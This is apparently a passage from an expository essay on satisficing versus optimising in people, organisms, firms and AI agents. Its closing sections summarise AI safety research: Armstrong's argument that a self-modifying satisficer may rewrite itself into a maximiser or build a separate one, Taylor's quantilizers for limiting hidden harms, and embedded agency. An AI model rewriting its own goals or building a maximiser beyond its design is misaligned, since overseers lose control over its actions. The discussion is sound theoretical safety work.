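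best program = the l that maximises V(l, M, E)

Here l is any program that the machine M can run, E is the environment, and V measures how well M performs in E when running l.

One of their examples is an automated mail sorter that receives a letter every two seconds and cannot store any. A slow program takes three seconds to read an address and gets 98% of them right, but it misses every second letter, so it sorts only 49% of the mail correctly. A fast program takes one second, gets 80% right and misses none. If these are the only programs the machine can run, the fast one is bounded optimal, though the slow one would be if letters arrived every four seconds. Neither program calculates how long to spend computing, so no regress begins.

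Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs, whereas satisficing is one way a program can work. In the earlier example, both machines satisfice, but the simple machine that accepts the first offer above 0.8 may be bounded optimal, while the same machine with a threshold of 0.5 is not. The defender can conclude at most that some satisficers have the best program for their circumstances, and each case needs separate evidence.

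Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to the human mind. They call a mental shortcut, or heuristic, *resource-rational* if it gives the best balance between results and effort among all those that the brain could carry out:

best heuristic = the h that maximises E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental effort]

E stands for the expected value. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people never have to solve this problem directly, because evolution, development and learning have already solved it for most decisions. They count satisficing as an example, citing Caplin and colleagues' finding that it is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly. But that finding comes from the mathematical model, and the students' standards did not fully match it.

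Lieder and Griffiths claim less than the original argument does. They do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, because evolution and learning have limits too, and they say it is too early to know how close people come. They present the approach mainly as a way to find out how the mind works. The researcher assumes certain mental resources, derives the best heuristic and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher can revise the assumed resources and try again.

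With enough revisions, this method could make almost any behaviour look optimal. But if the researcher fixes the costs in advance, it can show that people fall short of the optimum. In one common experiment, people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, answering at their own pace and earning points for correct answers. In 2006 Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out how much evidence a person should gather before each answer to earn points as fast as possible. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than this.

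### Whether evolution could find good rules

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that leaving the hard problem to evolution does not make it easier. They define the problem using a set of situations, a set of actions and a score for how well each action suits each situation. Evolution must produce a decision-making system of a given type whose average score meets a set minimum, without using too many resources to run.

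They proved that this problem is NP-hard for resource-rational systems. Every known method for solving an NP-hard problem takes time that, in the worst case, grows explosively with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing that a known NP-hard problem translates easily into it. For example, scheduling problems translate into puzzles about colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring areas match. A quick method for solving these puzzles would therefore also solve scheduling problems quickly, so map colouring must be at least as hard as scheduling.

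The result is equally awkward for those who reject optimisation. Rich and colleagues proved that the same problem is intractable for a mind that relies on a "toolbox" of simple heuristics, even when the minimum score is modest. Evolving a classical utility maximiser is easy by comparison, because a short program can search through every action, but running that program is difficult for the organism.

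Rich and colleagues add that random variation and selection cannot escape these limits. Their proofs concern methods that must succeed in every possible set of situations, though, while evolution has dealt with only one world, which may be an easier case. They themselves suggest that the world must be somehow "friendly". The proofs mean that nobody can assume evolution provided good heuristics just because the heuristics are simple, but they do not show that it failed to. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) describes why it is tempting to treat simple heuristics as rational: people clearly can use them, and it seems that they ought to when this brings high accuracy with little effort.

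### When ignoring information helps

The argument from costs treats ignoring information as a way to save effort. But ignoring information can also make predictions more accurate, even when information and thinking are free. Statisticians explain this by dividing the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the predictions are off on average. Variance is how much they would change if they were based on a different sample of data. Noise is the part that nothing could predict. Wheeler (2024), in *Supplement to Bounded Rationality*, illustrates bias and variance with shots at a target. A tight cluster away from the centre has high bias and low variance, while shots scattered evenly around the centre have low bias and high variance.

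Suppose a bird feeds at many berry patches. The patches' true average yields have a standard deviation of 1, and the yield on any one visit varies around the patch's average with a standard deviation of 4. After four visits to a patch, the bird could estimate the patch's true average from those visits alone. That estimate is unbiased, so its expected squared error is its variance, 4²/4 = 4. If the bird instead expected every patch to yield the overall average, and knew that average well, its expected squared error would be only 1. It would need more than 16 visits to a patch before that patch's own record gave the better estimate.

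The defender can answer that an ideal statistician would combine the patch's own record with the overall average. With four visits, the best estimate gives the record a fifth of the weight and the average four fifths, which reduces the error to 0.8. So extra information does no harm to an agent that knows how much weight to give it. But the bird would have to know both standard deviations to choose the weights, and if it estimated them from a few visits, it could easily lose the small advantage.

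Investors face the same problem, with more quantities to estimate. The economist Harry Markowitz developed a theory of how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of return and risk. To apply it to 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 average returns and 325 figures for how much the assets vary and move together. An investor who divides the money equally doesn't have to estimate anything. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal shares with 14 versions of the optimising approach on seven sets of data, and none of the 14 did consistently better. They calculated that the basic version would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

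That is 250 and 500 years, and markets would not stay the same for so long. In 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington defended optimisation, reporting that it beat equal shares when the investor used longer records or simple, plausible estimates of returns. The two findings are compatible, since optimising helps when the estimates are good enough. Equal division is not satisficing, because it sets no standard that an investment must meet. But it supports the general point that a rule can do well because it ignores information, and not only because it takes little effort.

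### Running to catch a ball

A fielder running to catch a high ball can do it by watching one angle, the angle between the line of sight to the ball and the horizontal. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in 1976 that a person who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, but the fielder doesn't need to solve them.

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed how this works. Suppose the ball spends T seconds in the air and travels horizontally at speed v, and ignore air resistance. After t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For a fielder standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle is the height divided by the distance:

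tangent = gt/2v

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. The table shows what fielders in three positions would see if the ball travelled at 20 metres a second and stayed in the air for four seconds.

| Seconds after the hit | Tangent at the landing point | 10 metres too far back | 10 metres too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.47 |

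The fielder should run forward if the tangent's rise slows down and back if it speeds up. A fielder who keeps the tangent rising steadily will meet the ball even if the wind changes its path. The ball's height above the eye falls to zero as it comes down, so the tangent can keep rising only if the distance to the ball also falls to zero.

In the 1990s the psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes tracked skilled fielders and found that they ran so that the tangent of their angle of gaze rose at a nearly constant rate. They reached the landing point at about the same time as the ball, rather than getting there early and waiting, as someone who had calculated the point could have done.

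Dawkins's "as if" description therefore correctly predicts that the fielder catches the ball, but it predicts the fielder's path poorly. A defender of bounded optimality could still say that watching the angle is the best program for a creature with human eyes and legs. That may be true, but the fielder is not doing a simplified version of the physics, because the rule works without an estimate of the ball's speed, the wind or the landing point.

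### Firms that survive

Economists have also tried to defend optimisation without assuming anything about how agents think, by arguing that competition removes those that do badly. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, used this idea to support a weaker conclusion than maximisation. When the future is uncertain, a firm cannot use "maximise profit" as a guide, because each action could lead to a range of profits and the ranges overlap. To survive, a firm only has to make some profit, whether by planning or by luck.

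Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. Luck can also last a long time. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started.

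In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that firms are unlikely to stay in business unless they come close to maximising their returns, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximised them. Artinger and colleagues quote his view that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic as long as its predictions are accurate enough.

An example shows how far competition supports each of them. Three firms make the same product at costs of $10, $9 and $8, and sell it for $11. All three survive, as Alchian's rule allows. If new competitors drive the price down to $8.50, only the firm with costs of $8 survives. The standard for being good enough therefore rises as rivals improve. But there may be a way to make the product for $6 that no firm has tried. Competition selects the best of the methods firms actually use, so it makes firms look like maximisers only if some of them already use a method close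 to the best possible.

Alchian doubted that trial and error would usually lead firms to the optimum. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, a firm cannot tell whether this year's method is better than last year's, because it never tries both in the same conditions. It can only find out whether its results are tolerable, which corresponds to Simon's two-valued payoff.

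Like Friedman, Alchian thought economists could still make predictions. If wages rise, for example, firms that use little labour for each unit of capital are more likely to survive, so the average firm will use less labour even if no firm changes its methods. Economists can predict the direction of this change without assuming that any firm is at its optimum before or after it.

### Natural selection as an optimiser

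Natural selection also sets a standard that depends on rivals. At moderate mutation rates, either the fast or the robust type from the last section could survive alone, but only one lasted when they competed. The cost argument is therefore most persuasive in biology, where the organism need not optimise because selection may already have done so. Yet after a very long period of selection, *E. coli* still leaves most of the information at its surface unused.

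In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists for dividing organisms into separate traits and explaining each as the best solution to some problem. If a trait looked imperfect, biologists would call it the best compromise between competing demands, which is the biological version of optimisation with costs included. If one such explanation failed, they would look for another. Gould and Lewontin compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. A dome on rounded arches always leaves such spaces, although the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces to hold them. Some traits may likewise be by-products of how organisms develop.

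Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that optimality models do not test whether organisms are optimal. The models assume optimality in order to test the biologist's ideas about what an animal can do, what limits it and what selection favours. Parker had used the marginal value theorem to predict that a male dung fly should mate with one female for about 41 minutes before looking for another, but the flies took about 36. On this view, the difference is a reason to look for something missing from the model. This is a good defence of optimality models as a research method, but it gives little support to the claim that every good-enough chooser is an optimiser, because the models assume optimality from the start.

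The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify that assumption mathematically in a series of papers that began in the late 1990s. Roughly, he proved that if every organism is doing as well as its options allow, selection has no expected effect on gene frequencies, and no new variant within those options could spread. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that organisms act as if they were maximising their fitness, but it does not show that real populations reach such a state.

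Genetics prevents selection from giving everyone the best combination of sickle-cell and normal genes. One copy of the sickle-cell version protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. If people with no copies survive 90% as often as people with one, and people with two survive 20% as often as people with one, selection will keep the sickle-cell version at a ninth of all copies of the gene in the population. Only about 20% of newborns will then have the best combination, while about 79% will have no protection and about 1% will have the disease. Selection cannot improve on this with these two versions of the gene, because when both parents have the best combination, on average only half their children inherit it.

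## Whether a satisficing agent is irrational or unstable

Settling for good enough may be a poor way to choose, even if it is a real alternative to optimising. Some decision theorists argue that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sooner or later give up things it values and get nothing in return. Some philosophers think it irrational to take less than the best when getting the best would require no extra effort or sacrifice. Researchers in artificial intelligence have also worried that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program would turn itself into a maximiser.

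### Paying to go in a circle

Johan Gustafsson (2022) opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more, so he gives the dean $20 to change the contract. Suppose a higher rank also matters more to him than $500, so that he prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean can then sell him the associate contract for another $20 and the full professorship for $20 more. He ends up with his original contract and has lost $60.

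The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argues from such cases that an observer can describe any agent that avoids dominated strategies as putting consistent relative values on everything it wants. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none.

In one of his examples, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, having lost three apples by trading at inconsistent rates. This seems to be a problem for Simon's forager, which has no rate for trading food against water.

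But the example assumes that more fruit is always better. If Alice needs only four apples and an orange, she still has enough. Similarly, if Simon's house seller regards every offer above $15,000 as equally satisfactory, a trickster could talk her into swapping a $25,000 offer for one of $16,000, but not for one of $14,000. A fixed standard limits how much an agent can lose to such trades. A standard that falls after disappointments gives less protection, because the trickster could first arrange disappointments to lower it.

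Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. His argument is therefore about what an agent loses by being inconsistent, and a limited agent may have to accept some of that loss.

### Refusing the last trade

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents are exploitable unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage give the conditions for such a representation, but they are not about exploitation. Money pump arguments are meant to connect the two, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent will respond to each offer.

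Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions assume it. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

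She could then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave her a dollar poorer. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would keep the album rather than swap it for the egg alone. This doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred the egg to the album.

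Thornley shows that this rule defeats every money pump for completeness. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and can reason backwards from the last one. He says that if an agent loses out because it lacks this knowledge or skill, its preferences need not be at fault.

One reply is that an agent following the rule will eventually behave as if it had a complete ranking, fixed by whatever it happened to choose first. This may be true of an agent that makes many related choices, but the ranking would then result from those choices and would not have guided them from the start. The rule also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so *E. coli*, whose chemical memory lasts for seconds, could not follow it for long.

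Thornley's rule does not cover the academic, whose preferences are circular. But if the academic foresaw all three trades, he could keep his first contract. He would have to consider each trade separately for the dean to exploit him.

Wild organisms rarely meet anyone like the dean, but they can still lose by going in circles. In an example Yudkowsky takes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. A bird with circular preferences among three bushes would waste energy flying between them. Natural selection should therefore tend to remove cycles that an organism often acts out, but there is little selection pressure against those that never arise in the wild.

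Consistency also does not guarantee that an agent has good goals. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research in which larger language models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals.

### Inconsistent organisms

Some living things have circular preferences. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes experiments on a tiny worm's responses to three odours. At certain doses, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Differences in how individual worms ranked the odours did not fully explain the cycle.

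A circular pattern can even be the best one. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can violate transitivity, because an option may soon disappear or a better one may reappear. For a simplified example, suppose a bird with plenty of time finds two of these three foods together:

| Food | Energy | Minutes needed to eat it | Minutes before it disappears |
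|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If the bird finds A and B, it should start with A, because B will still be there two minutes later. If it finds B and C, it can eat only one of them, so it should take B. If it finds A and C, it should start with C, because it can finish C before A disappears. An observer who recorded only its first choices would conclude that it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Yet the bird gets the most energy it can from every pair, and nobody could exploit these choices to make it lose energy. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* describes a related choice between eating a poorer food now and waiting for a better one that may appear.

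This explanation does not obviously fit the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with millions of nuclei that creeps over rotting wood and leaves. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested it with oatmeal at three concentrations, each in the light or the dark. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, they cut fragments, each of which becomes a new individual, from fed and starved moulds and first offered them two foods at a time. Bright light damages the mould, but starved moulds were more likely than fed ones to enter the light for concentrated food.

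The science journalist Ed Yong describes Latty and Beekman's results in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. When the moulds could choose only between 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% in bright light, they went to each about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added 1% oatmeal in the dark, few moulds chose it, but about 80% went to the 3% oatmeal and about 20% to the 5%. The same decoy effect also misled single ants.

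No fixed set of values for the foods explains this shift. It probably did the moulds little harm, since their even split beforehand suggests that the two foods were about equally good for them. To show that a decoy could do serious harm, researchers would have to use one to draw moulds to a clearly worse food. The result is also not evidence of satisficing, because a mould that accepted any food above a fixed standard would have had no reason to change its choice between the first two.

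The mould seems to choose by comparison because of how its body works. Each part contracts and expands rhythmically, faster near food and more slowly near light, and influences the parts next to it. The fluid inside flows towards the more active regions, so activity at one food source depends on activity at the others.

A good-enough method can still work well. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes an experiment in which slime moulds could explore two strips with different amounts of food before settling on one. Of ten possible rules, the one that best fitted their behaviour was to explore each strip in proportion to the number of rewards found there so far. This rule performs nearly as well as the best known rule and needs far less computation. It also needs no central controller, because each part of the mould can respond to the food it touches.

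### Turning down something better

So far the agent has lost out through a series of choices, but the philosopher Michael Slote raised a puzzle about a single choice in which the agent can see that one option is better and has nothing to lose by taking it. In one of his examples, an office worker has had a good lunch and isn't hungry. She would enjoy a free snack from the refrigerator beside her desk, but she feels fine as she is and doesn't take one.

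Slote defends the worker's choice in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*. He argues that a rational person may seek less than the best for herself and sometimes even reject what is better. The worker is content with what she has, which Slote regards as moderation, and she need not be worried about her weight or her dinner.

Philip Pettit gave the main reply in *Satisficing consequentialism* (1984), a pair of papers by him and Slote. Pettit accepted that people can have good reasons to adopt a policy of satisficing, but he thought it irrational to do so without one. For example, if the worker dislikes being greedy, she has a reason to leave the snack, and leaving it may be best for her overall. Otherwise, the pleasure of the snack is a reason to take it, and she has no reason not to.

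The disagreement is about whether a rational person must act on a reason when no reason counts against it. Slote's view is attractive for small pleasures, since few people would call the worker irrational. It is harder to accept when more is at stake. Someone who chose a treatment with a 90% chance of saving her life over an equally easy one with a 99% chance, only because 90% was good enough, would seem to be making a mistake.

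The puzzle does not arise in most of the biological cases, because the agent does not know it is turning down something better. A rock ant that accepts a nest has usually seen no other, and the homeostat stops at a setting that works without trying the rest. Organisms that can easily compare two options often take the better one, as did the ants that consistently preferred the richer of two foods.

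### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that satisficing may not last in an agent that can change its own program. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. For example, if its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and the level is nine, it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten.

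Armstrong's argument starts from a comparison. Let U be the agent's measure of utility and E the expected value. Then

E(U if the agent maximises U) ≥ E(U if the agent satisfices)

This holds because the maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and the satisficer sometimes does not. So if the agent could reach its level as a satisficer, it could also reach it as a maximiser. Finding a good plan may be difficult, but an agent that can improve itself may find it easy to rewrite its program and leave the planning to the maximiser it becomes. The agent has no reason to avoid rewriting itself this way unless something in its program forbids it.

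The argument shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to such an agent, which is weaker than the title suggests. If the agent's present plan already reaches its level, it has no reason to prefer the change either. A commenter on Armstrong's post supplied a case where it does. Sally, whose level is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect

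½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

This is below Sally's level. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and could expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one. She could also have met her level by deciding before the toss to refuse the first prize and keeping to that decision, so she needs to rewrite herself only if she can't stick to a plan.

### Agents that stay within bounds

Armstrong's comparison assumes that more of U is always at least as good. This is false for an organism's essential variables. A bird that stores too much energy, for example, can become too heavy to fly. Another commenter proposed an agent that gets a utility of 1 if it expects between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise. This agent would strictly prefer not to become a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong replied that it was already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that their disagreement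 was only about terminology.

Bounds do not remove the whole problem, because an agent can also maximise its certainty of staying within them. An agent that requires a 95% chance of keeping its energy store within bounds could still become one that uses everything it has to raise that chance from 99% to 99.9%. Armstrong gives the similar example of a maximiser that obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made. The homeostat avoids this because it does not estimate its chance of staying within bounds, and so has no such estimate to raise.

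The comparison also leaves out the resources that maximising uses up, and losing them could make the maximiser do worse. Armstrong himself mentions another exception, in which other agents punish maximisers.

The assumption that the agent can rewrite itself is false for every organism in the earlier cases. An ant cannot replace her standard for nests with a search for the best nest, and the homeostat can change its settings but not the limit that triggers a change. A satisficing lineage may still be unstable under competition, though for a different reason from Armstrong's. One of his commenters noted that an agent unable to modify its own code might build a separate maximiser instead. This concern applies to artificial agents and hardly at all to ants.

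### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Armstrong's satisficer has no rule for choosing among acts that meet its standard, and one of those acts may be becoming a maximiser. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that makes this choice at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one from the top share of the distribution, for example the top 10%.

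This limits the harm from actions that score well but have costs the utility function omits. A quantilizer that uses the top tenth can be at most ten times as likely to take any action as the original distribution is, so its expected cost is at most ten times as high:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the original distribution / q

Here q is the share of actions the quantilizer chooses from, and costs are never negative. Suppose one human action in 1,000 would cause a hidden disaster costing 1,000 units, and the rest cost nothing. Imitating humans has an expected cost of 1. If the quantilizer chooses from the top tenth of actions and all the disastrous ones are in it, it will choose one of them 1% of the time, at an expected cost of 10. If a disastrous action has the highest score, a maximiser will choose it every time, at a cost of 1,000.

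The same limit means that a quantilizer will almost never turn itself into a maximiser if humans would almost never take that action, however high it scores. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor also proved that no method can do better if all we know about the hidden harms is that their expected value is low under the original distribution.

Simon's house seller can work the same way. If offers arrive independently at random and she accepts the first that is in the top tenth of the market, her choice is a random draw from that tenth, which makes her a quantilizer even though she never ranks all the possible offers. An organism that takes the first acceptable option it meets may be similarly protected from options that look wonderful but are dangerous, provided such options are rare in its surroundings. A predator that sets out many attractive lures would remove that protection.

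MIRI warns that quantilizers depend heavily on the original distribution and behave poorly when they act repeatedly. For example, a quantilizer with a 1% chance of disaster on each choice would have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent choices. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one contributor said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

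### Alexei and Emmy

Much of this debate assumes an agent that can compare everything it might do, including becoming a different agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why real agents cannot do this. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind. Nothing in the game can alter his brain, so he never has to think about himself. He works out what each sequence of button presses would lead to and picks the best.

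Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is smaller than it, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. No fixed boundary separates her from her surroundings the way a screen and controller separate a player from a video game. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can change herself, and some of her parts may come to work against her.

Savage's agent is like Alexei because each of its acts is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is also like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer could run it.

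Even a trivial choice can cause trouble for an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world. Suppose Emmy can take $5 or $10 and knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $5. The probability that she takes the $10 is then zero, so the usual formula for what would happen if she took it divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that chooses by searching for proofs about its own actions. Given enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would get it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the program does not take the $10, and in logic a false statement implies anything.

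Like Emmy, organisms are small parts of the world they act on, though a bacterium does not reason about itself and so never faces the five-and-ten problem. Emmy's difficulties weaken Armstrong's assumption that an agent can safely turn itself into a maximiser, although Demski and Garrabrant do not offer satisficing as a solution to them. Emmy cannot be sure that a change she intends as an improvement will preserve her original goals. If she already expects to meet her standard, rewriting herself would put that at risk for a gain she does not need. Sally expects to fall short of her standard, so she has more reason to take the risk.
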